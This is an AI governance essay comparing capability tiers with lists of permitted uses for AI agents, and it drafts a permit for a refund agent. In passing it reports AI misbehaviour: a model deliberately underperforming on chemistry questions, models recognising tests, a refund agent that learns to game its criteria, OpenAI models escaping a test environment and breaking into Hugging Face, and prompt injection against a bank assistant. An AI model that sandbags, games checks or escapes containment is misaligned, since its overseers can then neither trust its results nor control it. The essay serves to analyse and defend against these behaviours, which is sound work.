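The predicate in a 510(k) application may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose a regulator accepts each new device if its sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's. If the original device had a sensitivity of 90 percent, its fifth successor could have a sensitivity of 80 percent even though every device passed its comparison. The FDA has no such fixed margin, but small differences can add up in this way whenever each comparison tolerates them.

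These chains can be long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one hip implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy, the implant's maker, had recalled it in 2010.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. They found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates, which makes an earlier device's safety record less relevant. They also found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components, but this is limited reassurance because a hospital may never notice that software has missed a diagnosis.

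In a broader study of 950 AI devices, Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, but the study doesn't show whether long chains of predicates caused the problems.

In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to avoid predicates with known safety problems or design-related recalls. This removes some bad predicates but doesn't stop gradual drift. A permit for an AI agent could stop it by using the FDA's rule for changes to a single device, which is based on the total change since the last clearance. If a retailer raises its refund limit from 200 euros to 240, then 290 and then 350, each step adds about 20 percent, but the total increase is 75 percent. A rule that required new trials once the limit was 25 percent above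 the last tested one would apply at the second step.

The agent may also widen its own permission. Suppose an entry allows refunds for goods that arrived broken, and the agent decides from customers' emails whether they did. If its developer rewarded it in training for closing complaints quickly, it may have learned to judge goods broken whenever a refund would end the complaint. Every payment would then appear to meet the entry's conditions. The retailer could have employees review a sample of cases and compare how often they and the agent judge the goods to be broken.

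### Testing a model half-heartedly

A developer that wants its model in a low tier can, without falsifying anything, write poor instructions for the test, leave out useful tools or allow only one attempt. If a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a cyberattack in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The developer could truthfully report either figure. A model trained to be safe may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, and a careless tester might count the refusal as inability.

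Outsiders rarely know how well the model could have done, so they can't easily tell whether the developer tried hard enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to try at least as hard as realistic attackers could, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. A regulator could also ask for the number of attempts, the tools and the staff hours behind each result. Letting an independent team try to beat the developer's score would be better still, because a developer can spend thousands of hours on a badly designed test.

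### Training just below a compute threshold

Nvidia's response to US export controls shows how quickly a company can design around a numerical threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips with data links of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the links cut to 400. A year later the government removed link speed from its criteria, which brought the A800 under the restrictions.

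A developer could likewise stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and improve the model in ways that use little more training compute. It would be hard to prove that it stopped because of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because work after the main training run had become a better investment. A regulator who saw only the compute totals could not tell that kind of choice from evasion.

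California's SB 53 makes evasion somewhat harder because it also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can't stop initial training just below the threshold and leave later training uncounted. The EU's remedy is stronger because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, but someone must first notice how capable the model is.

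### Moving a threshold or not declaring it

Companies that write their own tiers can also change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work with a higher one. According to Williams and Freund, the old threshold required Anthropic to produce an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, while at the new threshold it only recommends a "strong argument" industry-wide and does not commit to producing one itself.

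Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since a threshold set years in advance may prove wrong. However, when a company moves a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders cannot tell from the move alone whether its reasons are good. Anthropic could make its case more credible by reporting results under both definitions for a year, so that outsiders could see which models the old one would have covered.

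A company can also keep a threshold's definition but avoid admitting that a model meets it. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company $300 million in safeguards and delays, and that hiding it would cost $1.2 billion if anyone found out. The company gains financially by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. More expensive safeguards raise that percentage, so stricter safeguard requirements can lead to less honest ratings unless outside checks also improve.

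The old policy's exception for reckless competitors had a similar weakness. Williams and Freund think using it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that wasn't true.

Anthropic's new policy makes declaring a threshold met much less burdensome for the company, and in November 2026 it declared its research threshold met. That fits the argument about incentives, although one case can't show whether the company would have stayed silent under the old rules. However, a declaration now does much less to protect people.

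Anthropic's staff can also report possible violations anonymously, and many of them can read unredacted Risk Reports. An outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These checks should make it harder to hide a result that employees already know about, but they are less useful if the test never produced the result.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also distort a test without its developer's help. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people scored 0.92. In February 2026, the research group Apollo Research reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 frequently said it was being tested, and that the group's results could therefore provide little evidence about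 the model's alignment.

Recognizing a test is a problem only if the model behaves differently in real use. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo published in 2025, one model deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score could prevent its release. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage this, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

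In a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. A little training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This training is still useful for assigning tiers, because knowing what a model can do matters more to the developer than knowing why its first score was low.

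Tier systems depend more than situation lists on tests that reveal what a model can do. A model that hides a dangerous ability is placed in a lower tier, so it gets weaker safeguards wherever people use it. Under a situation list, an agent gets permission by doing a task well, and it can't fake a skill it lacks. But it could still game the test, for example by processing refunds honestly only when it believes someone is checking.

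The limits in a list entry offer some protection against misleading tests. If the payment system rejects anything over 200 euros, that limit holds even if every test of the agent was misleading. The retailer can also keep auditing a random sample of real refunds, so the agent can't reliably tell which ones will be checked. A developer can't test for dangerous abilities in the same way, because it would have to wait for someone to attempt a real attack.

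## Which harms does each method fail to cover?

Both methods leave some harms uncovered even when nobody games them. A situation list binds people who ask for permission to use an agent, so it has little effect on someone who steals one or on a developer that has not yet released its model. Capability tiers focus on a few dangerous abilities and do little to prevent harm from a weak model that helps decide who gets a hospital bed.

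### Theft and copying

Neither method stops someone who has copied a model's weights from running the model without a permit. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive wrote with RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to nation-states.

A rival can also steal a developer's algorithmic insights, meaning what the developer has learned about building better models. A follow-up report from RAND identifies 44 ways to do this and finds that these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organization.

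Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A single question in such a campaign may look like permitted use.

Tiers protect against theft somewhat better, because a higher tier can require stronger security before anyone deploys the model. The protection is still incomplete, since no company can yet meet the strictest security standard.

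### Use inside the developer

Developers use their own models internally before releasing them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that these models often have fewer safeguards and wider access than the public versions. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may be able to change experimental code or start a training run. Outsiders have no customer complaints or press reports to alert them to problems.

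A list of commercial deployments would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it involved models that OpenAI had not deployed commercially. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the break-in happened after OpenAI's systems escaped from a testing environment. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role only days later, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

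A regulator could extend a list to internal work, for example by letting an agent edit experimental code but not safety tests. Finding out what a company runs is harder. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need details about a system to show that they have authority over it, but often can't demand those details until they have shown that authority. New York's law helps by making large developers register, but the register covers companies and not their internal systems.

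California and New York also require quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must review their risk assessments when they decide to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A company could assess a system in January and then adjust it daily until March, treating each change as too small to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose a system's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Regulators would know more, but they would still need a way to check what developers disclose.

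### Deliberate misuse and open models

Authorizing agents by listed use situation misses harms from people who never apply for a list entry, such as criminals who want an agent to break into computers. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of users getting more out of a model than its developer could anticipate. Anthropic still controlled access to the model, so it could at least look for such misuse and cut it off.

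Open release weakens both methods, because once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no one can hold every user to a list, and users can strip out the safeguards that a tier requires. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the general concern. A capability test can still inform the decision to publish, but the developer can't reverse that decision if the test missed something.

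Running an open model with extra computation can also make it more capable after its release. Goemans and colleagues describe how this let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Many permitted agents at once

Suppose 2,000 shops use refund agents built on the same model, each with a daily cap of 5,000 euros. If thieves find wording that persuades the model to pay false claims, they could take 10 million euros a day without any shop exceeding its cap. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of shared weakness a monoculture.

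Harm can also arise from the way agents respond to each other. Suppose two wholesalers each let an agent raise a price by 5 percent whenever the other wholesaler does. After 15 rounds both prices have doubled, although every increase complied with a listed use.

Who can fix this depends on where the agents interact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. An organization that runs all the agents can change their rules itself. Organizations that share a marketplace have to agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

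A price cap in each entry would solve the wholesalers' problem, but someone would have to foresee the problem first. Capability tests of a single model are even less likely to reveal it, because the problem comes from how the two agents interact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, quotes one anonymous expert who suspects that people will lose track of "millions of autonomous AI agents". Nobody can yet test that guess at such a scale.

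### Weak models and untested places

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare careful drivers taking Ford F-150 trucks through a city at 10 mph with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph. The Fiats are far more dangerous despite being less powerful. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive job can do more harm than a large one in a laboratory.

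The sepsis warning system that missed two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan was much too simple to reach any company's capability threshold. The EU's AI Act covers some systems of this kind through its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic's rule on heavily relied-on systems wouldn't cover the sepsis system, because it can't act alone or deceive.

A strong model can also fail in a place where nobody has tested it. Frazier and Reddie give the example of a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it to analyse patient records, its answers may be much less reliable, but its tier stays the same. Frazier and Reddie want developers to disclose what data a model was trained on, so that experts could rate its suitability for particular uses. This would help a clinic rule out obviously unsuitable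 models, though testing a model on the clinic's own records would give better evidence.

A new setting can also make a model more dangerous. A government laboratory might combine the model with classified data on pathogens, which the developer doesn't have and so can't use in its tests. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

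### Would an FDA for AI work?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approval system for drugs and medical devices would suit the most advanced AI models. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and can block a product based on the results. This approach works for drugs largely because the regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and what is likely to go wrong.

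An AI product is harder to define than a drug. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients. But users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Researchers may therefore learn little about other versions from an accident with one.

The possible harms of advanced AI are also deeply uncertain. People may be able to list possible disasters without being able to give any of them a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Drug regulators, by contrast, know that many medicines can damage the liver and have established ways to estimate how often. Some AI disasters may also be missing from the list. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

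The third difficulty is that risks can spread. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone can steal an unapproved model and use it anywhere. A country with strict rules is therefore exposed to models from countries with weaker ones.

These objections apply differently to the two methods:

| Objection | Situation list | Capability tier |
|---|---|---|
| The product is hard to define | Weaker, because an entry can name the model, tools and task | Strong, because new tools or training can change a model's abilities after the test |
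| Nobody can estimate the harms | Weak for a narrow task such as refunds, strong for a broad one | Strong, because there is no record of past catastrophes to learn from |
| Deployers lack the expertise and information to test | Strong, because each deployment needs its own evidence | Weaker, because the developer runs the tests |
| Risks spread through theft or copying | Strong | Strong, although a tier can require better security |
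| Developers may work in secret or abroad | Strong | Strong |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. After five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but gave it no veto over new drugs, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could learn from experience in a similar way. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, this plan is risky if society can't easily recover from the first serious accident.

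### Regulating uses, models or companies

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should generally target uses. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming. Parents worry about unsuitable content, lawyers about invented cases and programmers about security flaws, so no single rule about the model can address all three concerns. Regulators who target the model can base their rules on little except technical features such as training compute, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

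Companies can also design around technical rules. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one way of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting crops may be just as risky.

AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo based on a discussion among experts, supports part of this argument. It finds that the FDA's approach translates "most directly at the level of the application", where someone can check whether a product is safe and effective. For a general-purpose model, identifying all the possible harms in advance may be intractable, and financial regulation may be a better guide. The memo also says regulators should demand evidence of benefits. Lists have an advantage here, because the maker of IDx-DR had to show that its software detects eye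 disease, whereas a model can pass through a capability tier without being useful for anything.

The case for regulating models is strongest for abilities that don't exist yet. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, calls the dangers of such abilities "anticipated" risks. For example, a future model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Training compute would only determine which models get tested, which spares small start-ups expensive tests, and regulators would restrict a model only if the tests found a danger. The article concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent.

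Some of those risks are no longer just anticipated, since OpenAI has confirmed a model as Critical in cybersecurity. This strengthens the case for testing advanced models. But the article also expected regulators to keep raising the threshold, which could exclude smaller models as they gain the same abilities. It deliberately does not address what to do about those models.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, whose other activities can make their products risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

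They give several examples of what a rule about models would miss. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of models together, each too small to reach a threshold. Or it might have one very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that has this dangerous knowledge. The two might be unsafe together even if each is fairly safe alone.

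Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules about uses have different gaps. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its users will rarely be able to detect this. Lawmakers also can't foresee every use, and when they try to cover many, the rules can become absurdly burdensome. Under a bill proposed in Texas, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

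Regulating companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model, because a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems. But this approach does little about small companies, so it would not protect a hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool from one of them. California's SB 53 already combines the approaches by considering both compute and revenue.

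### Where the sides disagree

The three positions differ less than they first appear to. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks may meet these conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. Goemans and colleagues want rules about models to continue alongside other kinds of rules.

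Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the worst harms will come from permitted deployments or from a model existing at all. If they come mostly from hospitals, employers and banks that use AI badly, regulators should spend most of their time on lists of uses. If a single stolen or misused model could kill thousands of people, regulators should pay more attention to what developers build and how they protect it.

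Wang and colleagues lean towards the first view partly because a dangerous model is only one step towards a disaster. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control some of these. This argument is good for biology but much weaker for cyberattacks, which need little more than computers and an internet connection. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a model can do damage before anyone has permission to deploy it, though it doesn't show how often this will happen.

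The sides also disagree about whether anyone can enforce a list once a model is widely available. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that limits on using or possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and worry about the loss of personal liberty. They admit that their own approach may also be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

A list can still work where users need the cooperation of an institution that follows the law. Drug regulation relies on this, because insurers and doctors can refuse products that lack approval. A payment company could likewise refuse refunds from an unauthorized agent, even if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download. But a criminal who attacks a power station with the same model doesn't need any such institution's cooperation. For such risks, Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good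 answer" and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to damage.

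## What would a permit for an AI agent contain?

The two methods can work together if a model's capability tier sets a ceiling, the most that anyone may ever authorize an agent built on that model to do. A situation list then grants permission for particular jobs below the ceiling. An agent may take an action only if both allow it:

permitted actions = ceiling(tier) ∩ list entry,

where ∩ means the actions that belong to both sets. A low tier doesn't authorize anything by itself, and a list entry can't raise the ceiling.

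Suppose a shop owner writes an entry that lets an agent run its own code on the payment server. She probably can't judge whether the model could use this access to break into other systems. The developer can test for that ability, so the ceiling could rule out her entry for a model with strong hacking skills. The entry covers her customers and refund policy, which the developer knows nothing about.

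A simple set of ceilings might look like this. The upper two tiers use OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical, but the limits are invented.

| What the model could do | The most any permit may allow |
|---|---|
| Nothing above a threshold for dangerous abilities | Any tool, including running code, on systems the deployer controls |
| Make existing ways of causing severe harm easier | The same tools, but only through a gateway that the agent can't change |
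| Create new ways of causing severe harm | Fixed functions such as "refund this order", with no code of its own and no open internet |

This ceiling is lower for stronger models because they could do more damage, and the list entry deals with mistakes. ExxonMobil's does the opposite, giving weak systems less autonomy because they make more mistakes. The last row would stop the most capable models from writing and running software, which is much of what customers want them for, so a workable ceiling would probably have to allow it in isolated environments.

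### Autonomy levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role of the user. For refunds, they might work as follows:

| Level | User's role | How the refund agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles each claim and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the claims, and the employee can take over any of them |
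| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the claims but regularly asks the employee for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the employee only for sign-off or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene |

The essay proposes autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. A government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company would then test the agent privately and issue the certificate. A new tool or environment could void the certificate, though minor updates might get a faster review.

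The essay suggests measuring autonomy by first running the agent without help, then adding more user involvement each round until the agent reaches a target success rate. This measures how little help the agent needs, but the certificate is supposed to limit how far it acts without help. A strong agent could finish every task alone and be rated level 5, even if its developer had designed it to consult people. The test therefore seems to restore the link between ability and autonomy that the essay argues against.

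An autonomy level is also too coarse to serve as a permit. Level 4 could include both an agent that pays out up to 200 euros and one that pays out up to 20,000. It could also include both an agent that needs a person to approve every refund and one that needs approval only for large refunds.

### The operating envelope

Cuneo and colleagues separate those last two cases in AI-GRACE, which has its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4. At level 2, a person approves every consequential action. At level 3, the agent carries out a defined class of actions alone and escalates anything outside it, as the refund agent does. The level only summarizes the actual permission, which AI-GRACE calls the Agent Operating Envelope. The envelope covers permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, accounts, data, tools, the parties the agent may deal with, limits, duration, and the conditions for escalating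 a decision or revoking the permission. Putting the permission in the envelope rather than the level seems right, because a payment system can enforce a limit of 200 euros but not "level 3".

The framework's example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and prepares payments for the client to approve. Each approval applies only to the exact payee, account, amount, currency and date. If hidden instructions in a bill make the assistant change the payee after the client has approved, the bank's payment service rejects the payment. If the connection fails after the money has been sent, the bank checks whether the payment went through before anyone tries again, so the client doesn't pay twice.

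In the example, the bank may build and test the assistant but not release it. The bank's existing payment service is good enough for ordinary banking, but nobody has shown that it works safely with the assistant. A permit for an agent should likewise not assume that controls that are adequate for one use will be adequate for another. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested whether their method leads to better decisions in real organizations.

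### Permission that shrinks with the evidence

An operating envelope can suit an agent on the day of issue and be far too generous a week later. Shajari addresses this with Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), which recalculates an agent's permission as conditions change. It distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies now. During a crash, the trading agent's tests in normal markets are still valid but no longer apply. Only evidence that meets both conditions can support the agent's current permission *A*(*t*), which can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner:

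*A*(*t*) ⪯ *A*(max).

The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". The system also keeps a version number, called an epoch, which goes up whenever the permission changes in either direction. Shajari illustrates its purpose with a delayed order:

1. The system approves an order under epoch 41, and the order joins a queue.
2. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42.
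3. A program tries to submit the order. The gateway sees that the approval belongs to epoch 41 and rejects it.
4. If the rules allow another attempt, the order needs a completely new approval under epoch 42.

Nobody edited a rule in this example, so a system that looked only for rule changes could have let the order through. The retailer could have the same problem. Suppose the agent approves a refund at 6 p.m. for payment overnight, and at midnight the security team discovers that thieves have taken over hundreds of accounts. Unless the payment system rechecks the agent's permission before it pays, the thieves will get the refund under the old permission.

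In Shajari's tests with a simulated broker, the agent's owner had capped each order at $30,000, and the policy in force allowed $10,000. When the market moved into an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated trades. The agent regained its permission when the market returned to a familiar state. In another test, the gateway rejected an order from epoch 1 after epoch 2 had begun, and the broker never received it. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

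With the same evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed live trades of up to 5,000 dollars. So the method does not determine how cautious a policy must be, and a reckless owner could satisfy it with a reckless policy.

The tests show that the software followed its author's rules. They don't show that it would detect a real market crash, because the experiment supplied the change of market state. Shajari acknowledges that the old permission stays in force if nobody observes a change. Shajari also sent the outdated order directly to the gateway instead of leaving it in a queue. With a real broker, the permission could change just after the gateway's check, and the order would still go through. The model also doesn't account for an agent that behaves better in tests than in use. Shajari did not measure whether smaller limits would have prevented any losses.

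### The refund agent's permit

A full permit for the refund agent might contain the following terms. The figures are illustrative.

- Holder: the retailer. Its head of customer service accepts the remaining risk and answers for it.
- System: one named version of the model, with its instructions and tools. The developer has confirmed that the model is below every threshold for dangerous abilities.
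- Task: refund a customer's payment for an order that never arrived, arrived broken or came back within 30 days.
- Setting: the retailer's own web shop, with verified customers who write in English or French.
- Tools: read access to order records, a refund function that pays only to the original card, and a function for messages to the customer. The agent has no web access and can't run code.
- Limits: 200 euros per order, 400 euros per customer per month, and 5,000 euros per day in all.
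- Approvals: an employee decides anything outside these terms, using the shop's own software. Nothing in a customer's message counts as approval.
- Evidence: 3,000 independent test refunds without a wrong payment, a separate test by people trying to cheat the agent, and four weeks in which it only recommended refunds.
- Monitoring: a log of every decision. Each day an employee checks five random refunds and five random refusals. An alarm sounds if claims for one product reach ten times their usual level.
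- Fallback: the agent completes or reverses the refund in progress, then promises the customer a reply from an employee within one working day. It may pass on a manager's safety warning. The payment system blocks further refunds.
- Reduced permission: after a recall or a report of stolen accounts, the limit falls to 20 euros per order and an employee approves every refund, including those already in the queue.
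- Changes that void the permit: a new model, tool, language or reason for refunds, a limit more than 25 percent above the tested one, or a higher tier for the model. The retailer may lower limits or remove tools without asking.
- Expiry: after 12 months, or immediately if the daily checks find two wrong payments in a month.

The limit per order stops the agent from splitting a 600-euro refund into three. The rule about customers' messages is based on *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which distinguishes information that may inform a decision from a source that has the authority to approve one. A photo can support a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken, but an attached letter from "head office" can't raise the limit. The vending agents at the *Wall Street Journal* accepted forged board papers, so this rule is worth including even though it looks obvious.

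Zhou and Zhang also point out that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. The refund agent's permission to read an order record doesn't allow it to send the record to an outside translation service. The permit would need another line to allow that.

The evidence requirement is deliberately modest. If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is plausibly no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At 100 refunds a day, that rate would mean about 37 wrong payments a year, costing at most 7,300 euros. Ten times as many trials would reduce that maximum to about 730 euros, but they could easily cost more than they saved. An agent that orders medicine would need much stronger evidence.

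The daily checks have limits too. If 2 percent of refunds began to go wrong, a month of checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad refund. By then the shop might have made 60 wrong payments, worth up to 12,000 euros. The alarm and the daily cap are meant to limit losses that build up faster.

### A more capable model in the same job

Suppose the developer releases a much stronger model six months later. The retailer can't swap it in under the existing permit, because using a new model voids the permit. The limits also stay the same until new tests justify changing them. The new model may be better at noticing that a photo of a broken vase comes from another website, but the retailer still has to show this on its own customers' claims. If the tests go well, the agent could get a wider entry that also covers vouchers or larger refunds.

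The new model may also belong in a higher tier. Say the developer finds that it can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, which puts it in the top tier. The refund function still fits under that tier's ceiling, since it accepts only an order number and an amount. But an agent with this ability might attack the payment system instead of using it properly, so the permit needs extra conditions:

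- A separate program holds the payment credentials and carries out the refunds, so the agent never has a password to misuse.
- Security testers use the model itself to try to reach the payment system from the agent's position.
- The monitoring software runs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

These precautions would help with a weaker model too, but they matter much more with a strong one. They also cost money, so a retailer whose old model handles refunds well might keep it, which would be good because a shop has little use for an agent that can hack a bank.

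### Who would issue permits?

The deployer knows the job best and could issue a permit in an afternoon. It has a fairly good incentive to prevent wrong payments, because it loses the money itself, but it gains at the customer's expense when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. The permit above therefore requires checks on refusals, and someone other than the deployer should occasionally look at the results.

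An outside auditor could do that. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require the developers of the most advanced models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The news site The Decoder reports that the evaluator would be barred from having financial ties to the developer. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient one. Auditors of agents would need a similar system, because a retailer could otherwise try one auditor after another until it got its permit.

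A regulator can inspect companies without their consent and penalize those that break their permits. The difficulty is that it would have to handle so many permits. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through its 510(k) route, and only a few dozen companies hold permits to test self-driving cars in California. If 20,000 companies each used five agents, they would need 100,000 permits, which would take about 33 years to issue at the FDA's 510(k) rate.

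Suppose each permit takes an official 40 hours and an official works 1,600 hours a year. The first round of 100,000 permits would occupy 2,500 officials for a year. If every company changed its models twice a year and each recheck took 10 hours, rechecks would occupy another 1,250 officials each year.

Standard permits would greatly reduce the staff needed. As with the listed drone flights, a company could declare that it meets ready-made conditions. If 95 percent of permits worked this way and officials spent 20 hours inspecting each permit in a random 2 percent sample of them, the agency would need about 210 people, including those rechecking the other 5 percent. If 20 percent of permits needed individual review, it would need about 770. These numbers are guesses, but staffing seems to depend more on the share of unusual cases than on the total number of agents.

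A sensible division would let deployers issue standard permits for easily reversible work, such as small refunds, with auditors checking a sample. Regulators could then concentrate on agents that might cause serious and irreversible harm, and on any agent whose model is in the top capability tier.

### Plans from autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's pace. Its main rules apply to the most advanced models, so it regulates mostly by capability tier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that licensed testers or government agencies would examine models for dangers such as biological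 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use.

The speed limit combines both methods, because a model's capability triggers the rule but the rule restricts only one use. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones could not help improve future models during a waiting period. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which leaves far less time to find a problem. The plan would set a ceiling for agents but would not list the jobs permitted beneath it, so it would have almost no effect on what a refund agent may do.

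President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes some of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord therefore regulates how companies organize themselves, somewhat as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, and does not authorize agents by listed use situation or by capability tier.

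That was a fair description in September, but the accord has since become more specific. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering whether to make the framework binding. A ceiling depends on developers rating their models honestly, and the auditors could one day check whether they do.

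Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, also from September, governs how the company's own models should behave, so it uses neither method. *THE Journal*, a technology magazine, reported that the draft puts human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

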